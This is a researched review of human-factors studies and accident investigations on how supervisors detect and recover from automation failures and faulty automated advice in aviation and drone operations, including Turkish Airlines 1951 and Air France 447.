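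Automation can also give people poorer feedback, so that even an attentive person misses a fault. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control, as the autopilot did with the icing in the Delft experiment. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to watch for unusual movements in the quantities they control. She also warned that a display designed for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones.

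**Skill loss.** Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around the target. An experienced operator who has not practised for a long time may control the process like a beginner again. They then have to wait to see what each action does, and if the result looks odd, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the control action.

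Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had blamed such a loss, but airline instructors had seen it. One training manager described above-average first officers who became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. His airline doubled their allotted en-route training time when they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. Many pilots chose to switch off the autopilot regularly to stay in practice.

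A remote supervisor never flies the aircraft by hand, so losing judgement matters more than losing manual skill. Wiener and Curry gave the example of an aircraft that is 100 miles from its destination with 40 gallons of fuel left, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour. It needs 50 gallons to arrive. Each figure may look normal, and only someone in the habit of combining them will see the problem. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and that they learn it properly only by acting on it and seeing the results.

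### Does more automation mean a slower recovery?

If being out of the loop causes the delay, people should take longer to recover when the automation does more. Kaber and Endsley tested this by dividing a task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation, according to whether the person, the computer or both performed each function. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute.

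While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out their choices and left the strategy to them. When the automation failed, they took longest to regain control at two levels of automation that let them line up targets in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought the students had been concentrating on future targets and ignoring the present state of the system. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, concluded that removing people from implementation helps in normal conditions but harms recovery from failures.

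Contrary to expectation, students had better situation awareness when the computer selected the targets, probably because they had less to do. At the level called "automated decision making", they understood the state of the task better but recovered more slowly. A supervisor who can answer questions about the situation may therefore not be ready to act on it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, some by hand and the rest with one of three automated aids. The first aid diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried the actions out once the student had confirmed them. Only students who had used the third aid had trouble when they returned to manual work, but insufficient checking of the automation occurred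 with all three aids. Having people carry out the actions themselves may therefore help them recover from a failure without helping them notice it.

Manzey and colleagues also described an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2002 that people recovered better after using an aid that acted on its own unless they vetoed it. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But they had also worked under different time pressure from the comparison group, and everyone improved greatly with practice, so the cause is unclear.

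In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The losses were greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. An autonomous aircraft that chooses its own route is well past that point.

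Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the result applies outside the laboratory. They had studied licensed operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms and did not find the predicted trade-off. Control-room crews are trained to work together and have alarms, procedures and long experience of the plant, whereas most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used simpler tasks. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the control-room studies had not created the conditions needed to reveal the effect, which concerns what happens when automation fails.

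The dispute then turned to what counts as a failure. In a 2024 article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined failure too simply, as automation that stops working or gives a wrong output. In complex plants, trouble also arises from interactions between systems, or from automation that does what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee. In the same journal issue, Dekker and Woods emphasised automation that is "wrong, strong, and silent", meaning that it misjudges the situation, has the authority to act on its misjudgement and does not show what it is doing.

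The critics are right that nobody should apply a percentage from an experiment on students to a control room. But their wider definition of failure makes the supervisor's task look harder, because automation that simply stops working is one of the easier failures to understand. A person supervising drones alone also lacks the colleagues who may protect a control-room crew.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) offers some evidence from working pilots, who answered questions about the situation while supervising delivery drones. They answered every question correctly on the ordinary tasks. Most of the wrong answers came during a task in which the weather turned bad without an announcement, and a correct answer depended on having noticed this and paused the deliveries. In one condition, only one pilot paused the system before one of the questions, and only that pilot answered it correctly.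 An average awareness score would have hidden this lapse, which was the most important one.

### Can anything shorten the delay?

Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expect. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied the idea to their own field, whose main remedies are training, procedures, design and more automation. Any of these can add to the problem it was meant to solve. For instance, a new alarm gives the person another device to trust and another source of false alarms.

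One remedy is to automate less, so that the person keeps part of the job. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots steered a simulated aircraft and watched its lights and gauges while automation helped them attack ground targets. They responded faster to the lights and gauges when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything. This is encouraging because keeping part of one task improved their performance on another. But the trials with automation lasted six minutes and had two abnormal readings a minute, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a single failure after hours of normal operation. Keeping a person involved also uses up the time that automation was supposed to save, which is a serious drawback if the same person oversees ten aircraft.

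Being involved may also help people diagnose faults. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, who gave 30 maritime students a system to help them diagnose ship faults. Some students had to enter values themselves, while others used a fully automatic version. Both versions gave the same advice, but students with the automatic one took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed the help, those who had entered the values solved problems in a more structured way.

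Another approach is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people detected automation failures better after a period of manual control in the middle of a session. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports a dissertation experiment with 30 people in which automation was on, in cycles, for between 0% and 100% of the time. The proportion, however, had little effect on situation awareness or performance, but it did change workload. Hancock also warned that each handover has drawbacks of its own. For remote supervisors, who have no manual control to practise, the nearest equivalent would be to plan some routes themselves or rehearse failures in a simulator.

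Rehearsal can include failures too rare to meet at work. Manzey and colleagues reported that people who had never seen an aid fail, for example in training, checked its diagnoses less. In their own second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable service did. Bainbridge cautioned against making the real automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. Training therefore has to teach general strategies for solving problems as well as specific responses.

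In the newest studies, researchers try to monitor the person's attention. Rouse had already suggested in 1981, as Bainbridge mentions, that a computer could check whether an operator's eyes were scanning the instruments properly. *Eyes on the Mission (2026)* describes a study in which people supervised simulated drones while an eye-tracker followed their gaze and the display guided their attention in real time. Overall performance improved with the guidance, but each person worked both with and without it, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In the first trial alone, people with guidance scored only slightly higher than those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The score also covered the whole mission, so it does not show how many seconds the guidance saved when something failed.

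*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals (2025)* uses bodily signals to estimate how well a person understands the situation. Participants watched dials, lights and an autopilot in a simplified cockpit and took over with a joystick when the autopilot failed. With a reliable estimate, a control centre could see when a supervisor needs a break or a colleague's help, but the estimate would not by itself make the supervisor respond faster.

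Guidance of either kind works best when software can identify which display needs attention. It can do this when an error triggers an alert, but an ordinary alarm may then serve the same purpose. If the error is silent, the software can only detect that the supervisor has not looked at a display for some time or seems to have lost track of what is happening. Guidance based on this might direct the supervisor to the right display sooner, but they would still have to recognise that something was wrong.

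## The 1990s onward: noticing that the machine has decided wrongly

When software makes a bad decision, such as diverting an aircraft towards fog, the instruments can look normal and no alert may sound. To catch the error, a person has to judge the decision independently, using the weather, fuel and airport conditions. Some of that information may not be on the screen.

*Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload* (Gil, Kaber and colleagues, 2012) gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Airline pilots replanned an arrival at Reno to avoid thunderstorms while keeping enough fuel. They either built a route point by point, chose between ready-made routes, or checked a single route selected by the software. After preliminary trials with expert pilots, the researchers set how far the aircraft would fly before the new route had to be ready. The times below assume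 a speed of 480 knots.

| Pilot's task | Distance allowed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Build a route | 60–80 nautical miles | 7.5–10 minutes |
| Choose between routes | 20–27 nautical miles | 2.5–3.4 minutes |
| Check one route | 10–13 nautical miles | 1.3–1.6 minutes |

These times are allowances, not measured response times, and they include entering the route into the aircraft's computer. The software's route in the third condition was also sound. A pilot who suspected that the route was bad and wanted a better one would have to go back to choosing or building a route, which takes several minutes.

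People may have several minutes to catch a slow error of this kind, as they did in the fog example. The greater danger is that nobody questions the plan.

### A poor route from the computer

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested whether a computer's proposal changes the plan a pilot chooses. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, replanned four flights around bad weather. All had the same maps and forecasts, but each worked with one of three designs. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as each case began.

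In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers deliberately made the automatic proposal a poor one. It ran east between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it calculated that the gap between them would stay clear. A route to the west was safer. The eastern route was chosen by one of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes, three of those who could ask for a route, and four of those who received the proposal automatically.

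Layton and colleagues wrote that the design had induced 40% of the pilots to choose a poor plan. This overstates the effect, because one pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion. With groups this small, a gap as large as one pilot versus four would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

The first case gives stronger evidence that the computer's proposal influenced pilots' choices. The proposed route passed close to the northern edge of a storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer chose it, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of the sketchers chose a route farther from the storm. Both routes were acceptable. To sketch a route, a pilot had to click on each navigation point in turn, and at one point had to choose between turning towards the destination, close to the storm, and staying north for longer. Pilots who faced that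 choice zoomed in and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

The pilots considered alternatives rather than simply obeying the computer. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten who received an automatic proposal worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers. Several of those given a proposal drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's route without examining it as closely. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he preferred the western route. The computer's proposal had become the default, and pilots returned to it when an alternative had any visible flaw. An autonomous aircraft would strengthen this default, because it would already be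 flying the route while the supervisor looked for a better one.

Taking the computer's help away can also lead to poor routes. In another case, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had not looked at the winds. In the San Antonio case, one sketcher flew around the whole storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

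### Omission, commission and the false engine fire

Automation bias means following or trusting an automated system instead of checking other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

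*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) looked for both kinds of error in airline pilots who flew simulated flights in a computerised cockpit. In the best-known event, a commission error, a message reported an engine fire but the other engine instruments showed no sign of one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots shut the engine down even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a real fire. When pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember signs that had never appeared, so asking people afterwards is a poor way to find out whether they checked.

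This error would have taken only two glances to catch, whereas checking a route takes minutes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fire message is as likely to be false as true, and that each of the other signs appears in 80% of real fires and 5% of false alarms. If the signs are independent, each missing one multiplies the odds of a fire by 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Two missing signs therefore reduce the chance of a fire from 50% to about 4%.

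A pilot might still choose to shut the engine down at 4%, because ignoring a real fire could be far worse than losing one engine, so following a false alarm is not always a bad decision. But these pilots' false memory suggests that many had not weighed the missing signs.

The researchers told some pilots they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The experiment did not control who felt accountable, however, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way.

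Researchers need a comparison group without automation to show that it causes people to miss these problems. Skitka's *Automation* reports such a test, in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response and gave instructions for responding, but it did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

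The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Only one student followed none. The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to 84. Total performance therefore favors installing the aid, but whether an operator should do so depends on what happens in the few cases the aid gets wrong.

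### Wrong advice in an emergency

Students pushing buttons have little at stake, and Layton's pilots were in no immediate danger. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) describes two experiments with pilots in simulated emergencies.

Chen and Pritchett asked 12 airline pilots to plan a path to a runway after a failure or other emergency, then fly it in a desktop simulator of a Boeing 747-400. A planning aid calculated the path that would result from a list of turns, descents and speed changes. Each pilot first flew six emergencies in which the aid worked properly. In a seventh, damage to an aileron reduced the aircraft's ability to turn left, but the aid used the opposite information in its calculations. For this run, four pilots had only paper charts, four had an aid that checked plans they entered themselves, and four had an aid with a plan already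 loaded.

Four of the eight pilots who had an aid followed its faulty plan. Three of these four overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway, as did two of the eight pilots who did not follow the aid. The overshoots after following the aid added an average of 178 seconds and 12.2 nautical miles compared with flights that did not use the aid. There were too few pilots for a statistical test, and Pritchett did not attempt one.

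Later summaries make stronger claims. Gil and colleagues wrote that pilots showed automation bias under the highest level of automation, because of high workload and time pressure. Only four pilots used that version in the faulty run, and Pritchett's report does not include the number who followed the plan. Pilots also did not always rely on the aid. In six of the 72 flights covering the first six emergencies, the pilot could not settle on the approach, and in five of those six the pilot was not using the aid as the main guide. Some pilots ignored good plans because they did not know how the aid had produced them.

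In the other experiment, which had a more serious outcome, twelve Army helicopter pilots flew a full-motion Black Hawk simulator with an extra display that diagnosed failures. In the last of 14 scenarios, the first engine was losing power and the second was keeping the helicopter in the air. The display wrongly diagnosed a broken shaft in the second engine and showed an instruction to shut that engine down. The torque gauges contradicted this diagnosis, though a quick look at engine speed might have seemed to confirm it.

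Five pilots disregarded the display and followed the right procedure. Four shut down the good engine and crashed. Two began to follow the display, reducing the good engine's power, but saw the conflict in time and recovered. The last also started to follow it, then stopped and landed, saying he "could not resolve the conflict". Every pilot had correctly handled a similar failure earlier in the session, so they knew enough to reject the display's diagnosis. But in the scenario just before this one, the display had correctly warned of a danger that no other instrument showed, which gave them good reason to believe it.

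Kalambi, Pritchett and colleagues, in *In-flight planning and intelligent pilot aids for emergencies and non-nominal flight conditions*, found that systems able to generate a flight plan had no significant effect on pilots' replanning, and that the kind of emergency mattered more. Whether advice misleads people seems to depend on how easily they can see a reason to doubt it, so the percentage of people misled will vary between aircraft and tasks.

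### Caught or missed, but seldom timed

Most of these experiments recorded whether people caught the error, not how quickly. Layton and colleagues reported no decision times. Chen and Pritchett gave every pilot 15 minutes to plan, and their results did not distinguish a pilot who saw the fault after one minute from one who saw it after 14. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds in the red, so a student who would have noticed at 12 seconds was counted as having missed it. The helicopter researchers tried to measure response times but could not agree whether a response began when the pilot named the procedure, took hold of a switch or finished moving it, so they discarded the times as unusable.

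The start of the error can be just as unclear. If the software diverts an aircraft to an airport and fog forms there ten minutes later, the choice was sound when the software made it. Detection time should then be measured from when evidence against the plan became available. A study that measures from the diversion will overstate the supervisor's detection time by ten minutes.

For these reasons, nobody should take a response time from a runaway control and apply it to a bad decision. A pilot who feels the aircraft roll has already received the evidence, while a supervisor looking at a bad route may have to go and find it. Any average would also leave out the people who never noticed, and with bad decisions there can be many of them. The share of people who catch an error by time *t* is:

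**share caught by *t* = share who ever catch it × share of those who do so by *t***

More time raises the second term but may not raise the first. Among Layton's pilots who received the poor route automatically, six of ten chose another. If those six had all decided within five minutes, allowing an hour would still have left the figure at 60%. No time allowance would then meet Beringer and Harris's target of covering at least 75% of pilots.

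### Do reasons, confidence or alternatives help?

In a second experiment, Skitka tested the simplest remedy, reminding people to check. Some students got the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and some were trained to check every instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 of six against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. People who have been warned about false instructions can check each one as it arrives, but they get no cue to check when the aid misses an event.

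Adding a second person did not reduce errors either. Students in pairs made about as many as students working alone, even though both were responsible for monitoring. The second student also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other work. A second person with no other task might do better, but few control rooms could spare one.

The helicopter display had six levels of detail, from a general warning to full recovery instructions. Pilots found it more helpful as the diagnosis became more detailed, but adding the consequences or telling them what to do did not make it more helpful. With recovery instructions, they were more likely to say that the display had slowed their decision, because they spent time verifying it. These are opinions rather than timings, but they suggest that instructions save time only when pilots are willing to follow them without checking.

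There is better evidence for showing how confident the software is. In a study McGuirl and Sarter published in 2006, 30 instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence, and the rest knew only its overall reliability. Pilots with the updated display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. Such a display can help only if the software's confidence falls when the software is wrong. The computer in Layton's study, which did not account for uncertainty in forecasts, would have shown high confidence in its worst route.

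Layton and colleagues suggested offering alternatives instead, such as the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. They did not test this idea and warned that people might consider only the options shown and miss a better one. Pilots in their study had compared two routes and still chosen the poor one, so the comparison has to show what is wrong with each option as well as its fuel and arrival time.

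Another approach is to help people earlier, while they are still forming a view. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) draws on experiments by Zhang and colleagues, including a 2024 study in which 32 professional pilots decided where to divert. One kind of support recommended airports, and the other continuously informed pilots about their options before they had to decide. Pilots decided faster when they had both, and continuous support helped them consider factors the software did not cover. Here the extra information saved time in the emergency because pilots had already taken it in. A supervisor with many aircraft would have less opportunity to do that for each one.

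Zhang and colleagues had also asked, in 2023, whether experiments exaggerate the problem. Volunteers often judge a long series of similar cases, which may make them complacent, and the team found signs that common study designs do encourage over-reliance. People who use a tool for years may also learn its weak points. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic controllers in the United Kingdom, found that they worked safely even though their tools were not dependable in all circumstances. The controllers knew where each tool could be wrong and had workarounds ready. They can learn this from a tool that often makes familiar mistakes, but the supervisor of an autonomous aircraft that seldom makes bad decisions would get little practice.

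Newer experiments on drones separate different kinds of mistake more carefully. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how the direction of a collision-avoidance aid's errors affects people's trust and reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining alerts about cyber-attacks on drones. It records each person's decision before and after they use the interface, so it can separately measure how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. A persuasive explanation could improve the first measure and worsen the second, and an overall accuracy score might hide the change.

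The second measure matters more for a supervisor facing a bad decision by the aircraft. But it applies only to someone who has already formed their own answer, and doing that takes up the time the advice was meant to save. A supervisor could not work out an answer for every turn that ten aircraft make, but might manage it for the few choices that are hard to undo, such as a diversion to a distant airport.

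## From 2009: airline accidents and the study of surprise

Flight recorders log an aircraft's speed, attitude and controls, and voice recorders capture what the crew says, so investigators can often time steps that the experiments on bad advice left untimed. In 2009 two airliners crashed after problems with their automation. In one, three pilots did not notice for more than a minute and a half that the automation had cut the engine power. In the other, an alarm immediately alerted the pilots to a problem, but they never worked out what it was.

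### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam in cloud. A first officer new to the route was flying, the captain was instructing him, and a third pilot was observing. An autopilot steered the aircraft and an autothrottle set the engine power. Both needed measurements of the height above the ground, which the 737 takes with two radio altimeters.

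The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes an approach in which the left altimeter wrongly read −8 feet. The altimeter did not mark the reading as faulty, so the autothrottle, which normally uses the left altimeter, used it. As the final descent began, the autothrottle switched to a mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing and cut the power to idle. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was correct, and kept the aircraft on the glideslope by raising the nose as the speed fell.

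The times below are approximate. The stick shaker vibrates the control column shortly before a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

| Seconds after leaving 2,000 feet | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Power goes to idle and the word "RETARD" appears on both pilots' displays | Error begins |
| 60 | The flaps are fully out and power should rise, but stays at idle | Sign missed |
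| 75 | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots | Sign missed |
| 85 | The nose rises higher than is usual on an approach | Sign missed |
| 90 | The frame around the speed figure turns amber and flashes | Sign missed |
| 100 | The stick shaker starts, 460 feet above the ground | Detection |
| 101 | The thrust levers move about halfway forward | Correction begins |
| 102–103 | The captain takes control, and the autothrottle pulls the levers back to idle | Correction undone |
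| 105 | The aircraft stalls | Too late to recover |
| 109 | The levers go fully forward | |
| 115 | The aircraft hits a field, killing nine of the 135 people aboard | |

For the first 75 seconds the aircraft did what the crew wanted. They had intercepted the glideslope from above, so they had to descend steeply while slowing down, and idle power suited both. The error became visible only when the engines should have sped up again and did not. The pilots in the 1967 landing experiments had missed passive failures in much the same way.

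The last 25 seconds are harder to explain. The captain and first officer were working through the landing checklist, which they should have finished by 1,000 feet, and the captain had just asked the third pilot to warn the cabin crew. During the checklist the captain called out "500 feet". The display showed that height on the right and, at the same eye level on the left, the speed, which was about 19 knots too low. The Dutch Safety Board also blamed the way modern displays show speed. A pilot can see at a glance that the pointer on a round dial is in the wrong place, but has to read the figures on a moving tape.

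The crew knew the altimeter was faulty. It had set off several false landing-gear warnings, and the third pilot mentioned the fault about 70 seconds before the stick shaker started. But their manuals and training did not cover how the fault could affect the autothrottle, so they did not know what it was doing to the aircraft.

Simulator tests at Boeing showed that a crew using the normal technique had about five seconds after the stick shaker started to begin a recovery. Someone, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers forward within one second. The response time was therefore about 99 seconds and the time available about 103, so the crew first acted in time. The recovery failed because the first officer apparently let go of the levers when the captain took over, while the autothrottle was still on. Nobody pushed them forward again for seven seconds. By then the aircraft had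 at most 450 feet of height, and a recovery needed at least 500.

The Board describes four later incidents in which pilots of other 737s met the same error. They took over the thrust levers within 10 seconds, and the airspeed fell no more than 4 knots below the selected speed. These pilots had better cues. In two incidents, both autopilots disconnected at the same time, and in another the first officer had his hand on the levers and felt them move.

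The error had also occurred on the accident aircraft on each of the two previous days. At Damascus, the day before the crash, the aircraft was supposed to slow from 209 knots to 155, so again idle power looked normal. The speed fell 16 knots too low before the levers went forward, and the faulty mode had been active for 94 seconds when the crew disconnected the autothrottle. They switched it on again, and when the error recurred, they disconnected it in two seconds.

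In July 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines 214 let their speed fall for a different reason. Their Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco, and the pilot flying selected a mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode that no longer controlled speed. No equipment had failed. The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the speed from falling too low. The crew noticed the low speed only after the aircraft had descended below 200 feet, and they began to go around below 100 feet. The aircraft struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

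### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The cockpit displayed incorrect speeds, and the autopilot disconnected, setting off a light and a loud tone. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The times below come from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

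| Seconds after disconnection | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One co-pilot takes manual control and soon pulls the nose up | Detection |
| 5 | A stall warning sounds briefly | |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" | Partial diagnosis |
| 31 | The left speed display is correct again | |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the flying pilot sets full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up | No diagnosis |
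| 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard | |

The crew detected the problem almost immediately and identified part of its cause within 11 seconds. They never identified the stall, which had become the greater danger, and none of the three pilots mentioned the stall warning.

BEA offers several possible reasons. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have drowned out the other warnings or made them seem less important. The co-pilots may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. The flying pilot seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, and could have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of high speed. The flight director's guidance bars had reappeared and were indicating a climb. Once the aircraft was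 deep in the stall, the stall warning also became misleading. It stopped when the airflow was too disturbed for the sensors to give valid readings, and at one point it came back after the pilot lowered the nose.

The flying pilot moved the controls within a few seconds, which a simple measure of response time would count as fast, but his inputs did not correct anything. BEA simulated the flight without them and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. His inputs therefore turned a problem that would have left the crew some time to think into a stall in less than a minute. BEA thought that, by about two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered.

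BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Those crews were not much better at diagnosis. Four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had applied the procedure for it. But they held the aircraft's attitude or descended, and apart from some deliberate descents, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The recorded loss of reliable airspeed never lasted longer than 3 minutes and 20 seconds. For this failure, a crew could do without a diagnosis if their first action was harmless, so a designer might gain more by encouraging a safe first action than by speeding up the diagnosis.

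### US Airways 1549 and the time to decide

The third well-known accident of 2009 provides rare evidence of how long a decision can take when detection is easy, although automation did not cause it. On 15 January a US Airways Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain chose to land on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* puts the touchdown three and a half minutes after the bird strike.

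Investigators had pilots test in a simulator whether he could have reached a runway. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the official American report, lists 15 usable runs in which the pilot turned towards an airport immediately, and eight of these succeeded. In one more run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and did not reach the runway.

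A single failed run cannot show how long the pilots could have delayed, but a later calculation put the limit at about 16 seconds for a return to LaGuardia. The simulator pilots also had the great advantage of knowing what was about to happen and where they were going. The investigators acknowledged, in papers quoted by CBS News, that an immediate turn leaves out "the time delay required to recognize the bird strike" and choose a course of action.

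The runway at LaGuardia was probably out of reach within half a minute, while the river remained possible for longer. A person who takes 30 seconds to choose between two options may find that only one is left, and may lose both by continuing to compare them. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB supported the captain's choice to ditch.

### Startle and surprise

Pilots often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably, but psychologists distinguish them. Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a loud alarm. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up, and attention shifts to the source. The reflex lasts a second or two, although the stress can last longer. Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive. It can occur without a loud noise, and it lasts until the person has found an explanation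 that fits.

In 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues built a model on this distinction between startle and surprise. A pilot can be startled but not surprised by a loud alarm whose cause is obvious, or surprised but not startled when an aircraft quietly does something odd. In their model, a surprised pilot has to replace one understanding of the situation with another, which takes mental effort and is harder under stress.

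Air France 447 probably involved both startle and surprise. BEA attributed the size of the flying pilot's first pull on the controls to startle and emotional shock, made worse by his lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. It found this reaction fairly easy to understand, but had more trouble explaining why he kept pulling. Surprise can account for that in a way that a reflex lasting a second or two cannot, because he had no explanation that fitted the alarms, speeds and movements of the aircraft, and he kept acting without one.

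On Turkish Airlines 1951, surprise also interfered with the correction. The crew pushed the thrust levers without first disconnecting the autothrottle, which the Dutch Safety Board took as a sign of "automation surprise". The crew thought they could set the power by hand, as they normally could in that phase of flight, but the autothrottle undid the change. The two-second response at Damascus was the opposite case, since the crew had just seen the error and knew what to do about it.

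An experiment with a simulated lunar lander gives a rough measure of how expectation affects diagnosis. Marquez and Ramirez gave five pilots a failure in 24 of 32 landings and another five a failure in only eight. The pilots who saw more failures were better at telling a real failure from normal flight and naming its source. Whether pilots flew by hand or let the automation land made no significant difference. Even the second group saw a failure in a quarter of its landings, far more often than any airline pilot does.

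### Does training for the unexpected help?

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but they usually know what is coming. The two co-pilots of Air France 447 had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Both had also done an exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it simulated the failure near the ground and without the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic. BEA thought these differences may explain why they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure they had learned.

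Casner, Geven and Williams tested this problem directly in 2013. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots must practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced every emergency both in the form familiar from training and in a less predictable one. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. Regular training had taught them how to respond once they had identified an emergency, but had given them little practice at identifying it.

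Landman's team found a similar effect in a 2017 experiment on stall recovery. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. All of them knew the procedure, so their difficulty was in using it at short notice.

In 2018 the team tested whether less predictable training would help. It trained two groups of ten pilots to handle aircraft that had become hard to control. One group practised in a predictable order, while the other met varied problems without knowing which would come next. In a surprise test soon after the training, the second group was better at applying what it had learned. The groups were small, and the test does not show whether the benefit would last until an airline pilot needs the skill, which may be years later.

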